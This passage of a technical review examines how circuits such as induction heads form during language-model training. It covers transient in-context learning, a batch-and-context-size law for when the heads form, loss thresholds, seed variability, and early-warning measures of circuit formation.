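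Among the cases here, the loss log contains an obvious clue only for the outlier seeds, 3 and 4. Loss spiked around step 83,000 for seed 3 and step 123,000 for seed 4, and the neuron counts rebounded at the same points. None of the 12 neurons in seed 3's set at step 50,000 remained in its final set, and only one of seed 4's 35 did. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to make verbs agree and had to relearn it. Seed 3 kept the ability, so its loss spike was a better sign of the change than the agreement test.

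### An ability that fades while the loss falls

In the cases so far, the model kept a behaviour but changed how it was produced. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports a case where the ability to learn in context itself faded.

Singh and colleagues trained models on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by one more image to label. The right label always appeared in the context, next to other images of the same character. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either look the label up in the context or memorise it. To distinguish the two strategies, they tested the models on sequences that assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random, so memorised labels didn't help.

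Accuracy on this test rose well above chance, then declined as training continued, although the training loss was still falling. An earlier study with the same settings did not show the decline because training stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

The model already labelled the training sequences perfectly, but its cross-entropy loss could still fall if it became more confident. Raising the right label's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the loss from 0.010 to 0.001 nats. Singh and colleagues suggest that looking up a label is always slightly imprecise, because softmax attention can't put all its weight on the matching items. Memory could then have a small advantage late in training, even though both strategies give the right answer.

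The decline occurred at every model depth they tried. More characters, and a moderately uneven mix of common and rare ones, delayed it. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it altogether within the length of the runs, but too strong a penalty brought it back. None of the experiments used a large language model, and natural text has the kind of variety that delayed the decline. Two other studies also bear on how general the effect is:

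- *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) reproduced the decline. As the training loss slowly fell, a solution that fitted the training data better replaced one that worked better on unfamiliar data.
- *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) found no decline in one artificial task and only a partial one with handwritten characters. It expects in-context learning to fade when it ends up less accurate than memory.

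The second condition may often fail in ordinary text, where much of the useful information is specific to one document and a model can't have memorised it.

### When two mechanisms share a part

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler version of the task to see what happens to the heads. The models had two attention layers and saw only two labelled images before the query. The late strategy was a hybrid in which the model remembered which label went with the character, but could use it only if that label was somewhere in the context.

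Both strategies used the same second-layer heads, but the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. Without information about the preceding image, the second layer could no longer match the query to a labelled example. Instead, it matched the query directly to the label the model had memorised for it.

Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining weights from different points in the run. When they replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the final one, those checkpoints still behaved much as before, including those that relied on the context. When they kept the first layer fixed at a given checkpoint, the model's strategy stopped changing from then on. Testing only whether the model needed its second-layer "induction heads" would therefore give the same result before and after the strategy changed.

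The shared layer also helped the temporary strategy to form. A model trained from scratch on data that only in-context learning could solve stayed on a long plateau. It learned quickly when given the second layer of a model that had finished the ordinary run, although by then that layer was part of the competing mechanism. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

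Their mathematical model shows how the loss can fall throughout. In a version with single numbers in place of vectors, and with the shared parts already learned, it becomes

$$L = \big((1-a)^2+\mu\big)(1-d)^2 + \alpha\,a^2d^2$$

Here $a$ is the first-layer part for in-context learning and $d$ is the part for the memory-based strategy. The constant $\mu$ makes in-context learning slightly worse in the long run, and $\alpha$ penalises having both. With $\mu$ and $\alpha$ at 0.1, as in the original simulation, the loss at four points is:

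| State | $a$ | $d$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither strategy | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| In-context learning only | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Partway through the switch | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.023 |
| Memory-based strategy only | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In-context learning is quicker to learn, so it removes most of the loss. The slower strategy then removes the rest, and $a$ returns to zero. The total loss does not show when one strategy overtakes the other.

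Based on the model, removing the long-run disadvantage of in-context learning should also preserve it. In-context learning did persist when the image in the context was identical to the query, rather than another drawing of the same character. This also worked in a 12-layer model, although the comparison run without this change lost the ability so slowly that some of it remained.

### Equal loss, different mechanisms

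The loss can't be used to identify which heads in a layer do a particular job, because the layer adds up the outputs of its heads. Exchanging two heads' complete sets of weights therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. The heads in a 16-head layer can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, all with exactly the same loss. Training doesn't exchange heads in one step, but one head can gradually take over another's job, with much the same result.

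Differences in strategy matter more because they can affect what the model does on unfamiliar text. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that models with the same pretraining loss could perform differently on later tasks, especially when the loss was close to its minimum. At equal loss, larger models did better than smaller ones, and the training algorithm also affected performance. The study didn't examine circuits, so it doesn't establish that each difference came from a different mechanism.

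The checkpoint with the lowest training loss isn't always the best one to keep. In the image-labelling experiments, it had lost much of its in-context learning. Testing on held-out data of the same kind might not have revealed this, because both strategies give the right label there too.

The 2025 study distinguished the strategies by swapping the labels of the two images in the context, so that a model relying on the context would give one label and a model relying on memory the other. Accuracy measured against the swapped labels peaked while in-context learning dominated, then fell to zero as the memory-based strategy took over. Researchers could run a similar test on a language model at each checkpoint, using passages that contradict a well-known fact, and record the results alongside the loss.

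## Whether loss or the training set-up predicts when a circuit forms

If a circuit always formed at a certain loss, developers could use scaling laws to forecast before a run when it would form. Aoyama and colleagues found another way to predict the step at which induction heads start to form, which requires no loss values. It uses two settings chosen before training, the number of sequences in a batch and the number of tokens in each sequence.

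### A law based on batch and context size

They trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters from scratch on a billion tokens of English web text. With the 50-million-parameter model, they varied the batch from 4 to 512 sequences while keeping the context at 1,024 tokens, then varied the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens while keeping the batch at 16. Contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never produced induction heads. For the rest, they dated formation by the first knot in the prefix-matching score and fitted

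$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

where $U$ is the number of steps, $B$ the batch size and $C$ the context length. Each step covers $BC$ tokens, so the number of tokens is

$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Doubling the batch size makes the heads form after 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens. Doubling the context length cuts the steps by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%. So neither the step count nor the token count alone is a good measure for comparing when heads form in runs with different set-ups.

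Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences and contexts of 2,048 tokens give

$$U = \frac{574{,}000}{1024^{0.37}\times 2048^{0.62}} \approx 390$$

or about 0.82 billion tokens. Using the exponents to four decimal places moves this to about step 410, or 0.86 billion tokens.

The next table compares the law's predictions, using the more precise exponents, with the measured steps for the six set-ups that Aoyama and colleagues trained three times. The paper evidently gives the measured steps as base-10 logarithms, which are converted to step counts here.

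| Batch | Context | Measured step (average of three seeds) | Step from the law | Measured tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 16,000 | 21 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,800 | 28 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,900 | 53 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,900 | 94 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,350 | 127 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 | 426 |

The measured step varies 25-fold, but the law's predictions are never off by much more than a factor of 1.5. That makes the law useful for forecasting, given that it uses only two settings.

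The law is less precise than its correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts suggests. Both counts contain the known factor $BC$, which varies by more than three orders of magnitude. Even a rule that induction heads always form at the same step would give token counts that correlate at well over 0.9 with the law's, on a logarithmic scale. Cross-validation is a fairer test. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to four fifths of their 35 models and predicted the rest, and the law explained between 77% and 93% of the variance in the held-out models. However, six of the 35 are Pythia models with the same batch and context, so when some of them were held out, others usually remained in the fit. Because the law was fitted to Pythia models, step 390 was also not an independent prediction for Pythia.

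Model size did not add significantly to the regression. Its estimated exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. For a hundredfold increase in size, that interval is consistent with anything from a 45% reduction in the number of steps to a 78% increase. The result suggests that size has no large effect, but it doesn't prove that size has no effect at all.

The small models in Anthropic's study of induction heads provide a rough test of the law outside the fitted data. They trained on about a million tokens per step in contexts of 8,192, or about 128 sequences per batch. The law predicts a transition at about 0.4 billion tokens, but it occurred at about 1 to 3 billion. Part of the gap may come from different rules for dating the transition, but the contexts were also four times longer than any in the fit, and the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion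 tokens.

The law has no term for the learning rate. In the runs by Aoyama and colleagues, warm-up ended after 10 million tokens, before any of the dates in the table. Pythia's warm-up lasts about 1,430 steps, so its induction heads start to form at a fraction of the peak learning rate. A developer who used the law for a run with an unusually long or short warm-up would be extrapolating.

The law also seems to fail at long contexts. In a series with batches of 128, circuits seemed to form later at the largest context lengths, the opposite of what the law predicts. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context gives each step more tokens and more repetition to learn from, but also makes the right earlier token harder to find. If the benefits level off first, the added difficulty would delay formation. They consider this explanation plausible but not established.

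### Why measured dates for Pythia are later

Other dates for Pythia's induction heads fall after step 390, but they mostly come from different rules.

| Source | Rule | Step | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues | First knot of the best head's score, from the law | 390 to 410 | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| Aoyama and Wilcox | First crossing of a threshold | about 1,000 | about 2 |
| *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* | Visible rise in the top 2% of heads, at eight checkpoints | about 1,000 | about 2 |
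| Xu | Selectivity of 50 in head L4·H4 of Pythia 1B | 512 to 3,000 | 1.07 to 6.3 |

The first row gives the step where the score begins to climb, and the other rows give steps where it is already high. The spacing of checkpoints widens the gap between these steps, as it did for L4·H4. Suppose the best head scores 0.02 at step 256, 0.10 at step 512 and 0.60 at step 1,000. A straight line through the last two points reaches the starting score of 0.02 at about step 434, close to the step the law predicts. Someone looking for the first checkpoint with a score above 0.3 would report step 1,000 from the same scores.

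### What the text has to contain

Batch size and context size can't produce induction heads unless copying earlier text helps predict the next token. Aoyama and colleagues use two quantities to describe how much it helps. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. *Reliability* is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", with each word a token, three of the nine tokens are repeats ("the" twice and "cat" once), so the frequency is 0.33. Only the last "the" is followed by a word that had followed it before, so the reliability is also 0.33.

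They trained 60 models on artificial text that kept the word-pair statistics of web text but had set levels of frequency and reliability. Heads formed above a boundary of roughly

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

Reliability matters more than frequency for whether induction heads form. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many repeated pairs as text with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, but only the first produced induction heads. At a reliability of 0.1, they did not form at any frequency.

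The boundary doesn't carry over directly to natural text. In 64-token stretches of the web text used for the main experiments, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability only 0.07. Both are well below the boundary, but induction heads still formed. A likely reason is that names and technical terms repeat very reliably while common words don't, so an average over all tokens hides the tokens for which copying works well. Other properties of the artificial text mattered mainly near the boundary, where only text with a few very common words, many rare ones and groups of words that behave alike produced the heads.

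Repetition seems to affect how steeply the score rises more than when the rise begins. When Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of natural text chunks that contained a repeated pair, the slope increased closely with that share (rank correlation 0.93). The rise also tended to start earlier with more repetition, but that correlation (−0.64) wasn't significant in so few models. Because a steeper rise reaches any fixed threshold sooner, a forecast of when a head will pass a threshold needs to take the data into account, even if a forecast of the first knot doesn't.

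### What a single loss value can mark

If induction heads form at the same step in small and large models, and larger models have a lower loss at that step, then no single loss value can predict when they form in both. A large model will reach the value that fits a small model before its own induction heads form.

The argument is sound, but how much it matters depends on how far loss differs between model sizes early in training. Dahiya and Blondin's measurement for Pythia 160M, 3.73 nats at step 1,000, is one data point. A proper check would measure the loss of several model sizes on the same text, at step 512 as well as step 1,000. The 160M model's loss curve allows a rough estimate of the effect. Its loss fell by an average of 0.7 nats per doubling of steps up to step 1,000 and by 0.32 nats per doubling from there to step 10,000. If a larger model's loss were 0.3 nats lower when the circuit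 formed, a threshold taken from the smaller model would date the larger model's circuit too early by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9 in steps.

An error of that size is no larger than the law's own prediction errors or the differences between rules for dating when a circuit forms. The gap may be smaller still in practice, because models of different sizes tend to have similar losses at the start of training. Within one model family, a loss threshold could be a tolerable rough guide to when induction heads form, although it would be wrong in principle. It would still fail for a one-layer model, whose loss falls without the heads ever forming.

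Varying the batch and context may also fail to show whether the law or a loss threshold better predicts when a circuit forms. The product $UB^{0.37}C^{0.62}$, which Aoyama and colleagues call the number of "token-weighted updates", could be a good measure of how much a model has learned in general. The loss would then depend on the same product, and for models of one size the law and a loss threshold would predict the same formation steps. Only a comparison across sizes or architectures would distinguish the two predictors.

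A finished model's loss can't be used to work out when its induction heads formed. In the series with contexts of 1,024 tokens, the heads formed earlier with larger batches, but the final validation loss fell only until the batch reached 64 sequences and then rose again. Two models can therefore end with the same loss even though their heads formed at very different steps. All the runs covered a billion tokens, so a model with a batch of 512 gets only about 1,900 updates. It forms induction heads after about 810 updates, which leaves few for learning everything else.

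### Abilities that appear at a fixed loss

The best evidence for loss thresholds comes from tests of behaviour. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 test sets against training loss instead of model size or number of training tokens. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did about as well as a larger one with the same loss.

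Scores on eight of the tests improved steadily as the loss fell. Scores on the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 nats per token, then began to improve. The threshold was about the same for the three models trained longest, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On the exam questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy, so the all-or-nothing scoring of individual questions didn't create it.

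The shared curve is much stronger evidence than a correlation within one run. The three models had different losses at the same number of tokens, so their curves would have separated if token count were what mattered. Loss is evidently the better variable for developers who want to forecast exam scores within one model family.

The result is harder to apply to circuits. Du and colleagues saved checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart, and induction heads normally form within the first few billion, so they would have finished forming before the first data point. Heads that form later, such as function-vector heads, could form within the period the checkpoints cover, but Du and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals.

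Equal scores also don't imply equal mechanisms, because an average over many skills can hide when each one appears. Equal loss doesn't always mean equal performance either, since *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* found that larger models did better at the same loss. Du and colleagues kept the text, tokenizer and architecture fixed, and they include that condition when they state their conclusion. They found one exception in the published curves for LLaMA, another family of models, where the 65-billion-parameter model did worse early in training than smaller models with the same loss. They suggest that smoothing of the curves may be responsible.

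Their method would work well for circuits. One could plot the best head's prefix-matching score against the loss for several model sizes, using closely spaced early checkpoints, to see whether the curves for different sizes coincide.

### How much of the timing is chance

Neither predictor can distinguish two runs that differ only in their random seed, because the law predicts the same step for both and their loss curves are usually almost identical. If such runs form a circuit at very different steps, chance limits how accurately loss or the set-up can predict when it forms.

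Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found large differences of this kind in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. One task gave the model a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply. Some of the smaller models never succeeded. The step at which the other models began to succeed varied widely and was earlier on average for larger models.

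The new ability depended on attention. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and imposed them on the preceding checkpoint. This restored most of the missing probability for that answer, so the earlier model had apparently learned to use the relevant information before it learned to attend to it. The researchers excluded heads that were becoming attention sinks, although many of these were among the most influential, so the interpretable heads are only part of the explanation.

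These results seem to conflict with those of Aoyama and colleagues, who found similar formation steps across three seeds. Within each of their six set-ups, the standard deviation was between 2% and 16% of the formation step, or about 10% when pooled. Even allowing for the small number of runs, the typical spread is unlikely to be much above 17%, provided it is similar across set-ups. Some of that agreement may come from the shared checkpoints. When the model with the largest batches formed its heads, its checkpoints were 100 million tokens apart, about a quarter of the tokens needed to reach formation, so the step between checkpoints had to be estimated from the fitted line.

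The two studies measured different things, however. Aoyama and colleagues dated when the highest score among the heads, averaged over a random test sequence, began to rise, regardless of which head rose first. Baherwani and colleagues dated the first checkpoint at which the model's top answer to a single prompt was right. That depends on the heads, on how later layers use them and on the competing answers to that prompt.

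The choice of prompt accounted for much of the variation. The same model learned to solve different prompts for the same task at different training steps. All ten 410-million-parameter models solved the main number prompt, but only seven appear in a comparison limited to models that solved every version of it. In those seven, the sets of influential heads for two prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for random sets. The step at which a model first solves one prompt is therefore a noisy estimate of when the underlying circuit forms.

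The findings on model size may also conflict less than they seem to. Two of the five sizes in the study of prompts, 14 and 31 million parameters, are smaller than any model Aoyama and colleagues trained, and the small models were the ones that failed. When Aoyama and colleagues measured when recall accuracy emerged, rather than when a head's score rose, size still had no significant effect. Very small models may struggle to use an induction head to produce a correct answer.

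Results from many seeds support distinguishing the broad course of training from particular abilities. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released the additional seeds for these five sizes and found that the main phases of training were highly consistent. Models of every size began to answer better than chance around step 1,000. But two runs of the same size often disagreed on individual questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement reached about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there.

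*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a sharper split on a harder task, adding numbers longer than those in training. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that did well and one that did badly, with few in between. Researchers could see a sudden breakthrough or a smooth improvement as model size changed, depending on which seed they followed. The experiment tested whether an ability appears by the end of training, not when it appears, but it shows that a single run at each size can be misleading.

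For induction heads, chance seems to be a minor source of error compared with the batch, the context and the dating rule. This may not hold for circuits that need a rarer pattern or more heads. Baherwani and colleagues give a reason, using an artificial task where each output depends on a few hidden input positions. Models trained from different seeds found the positions in a different order and at different times, and longer inputs made the search harder. When they biased the attention towards the right positions, the model learned almost at once.

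### Earlier warnings and prospective tests

Some internal measures, such as the participation ratio and the restricted loss in grokking, change before the loss visibly changes or before a circuit passes the usual threshold. However, researchers found these two measures by working backwards from fully trained models.

The average rank of the correct token on a repeated sequence is easier to track, because it requires no search through the heads. For Pythia, the formulas of Aoyama and colleagues predict that this rank starts to improve at about step 320, some 90 steps before the prefix-matching score starts to rise. For batches of 16 and contexts of 1,024, however, the rank starts to improve about 500 steps after the score. Because the order depends on the training set-up, the rank can't serve as an early warning.

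Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied the whole model instead of single heads. They took the final vector for the last token of each of 15,000 text sequences and used a score called RankMe to measure how many independent directions these vectors used. In OLMo 2 and Pythia models, this number fell during warm-up, rose two- to threefold, then fell again, while the loss declined almost throughout. In the Pythia models, most of the improvement on factual questions came during the second fall.

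The measure shows changes that the loss curve doesn't, but it has several drawbacks as a warning that a circuit is about to form. A peak is recognisable only after the measure has started to fall, and in a long OLMo 2 run it rose and fell more than once. The first phase coincides with warm-up, which in Pythia is also when induction heads form, so the learning-rate schedule could be causing both. Li and colleagues relate the phases to test scores and to the memorisation of common phrases, not to particular heads.

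None of these signals has yet passed a prospective test, in which researchers predict when a circuit will form before the run reaches that point and then check. The cross-validation of the batch-and-context law comes closest, but it used completed runs with overlapping set-ups.

An experiment by Baherwani and colleagues shows why such tests should also vary the data. They trained 160-million-parameter models with Pythia's settings on a different web corpus, and first trained some of the models briefly on artificial sequences. The law predicts the same formation step for all of them because they used the same batch size and context length in the main phase. The models that had seen artificial sequences tended to start repeating patterns from the context earlier in training, and their loss was lower after 5,000 steps. The difference in loss was therefore consistent with the earlier repetition,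 which the law did not predict. But these models did not consistently learn to continue numbered lists any sooner. The experiment used only four seeds, so the differences are uncertain.

A fair test of the two predictors would take little compute. For batches of 64 sequences and contexts of 512 tokens, the law predicts that induction heads start to form at about step 2,700, or 87 million tokens, whatever the model's size. Researchers could take a loss threshold from one small model, publish both predictions, and then train several larger sizes with a few seeds each. If the heads form near step 2,700 at every size while the loss at that step differs, the law is the better predictor. If the larger models form them earlier and at the same loss, the threshold is better.
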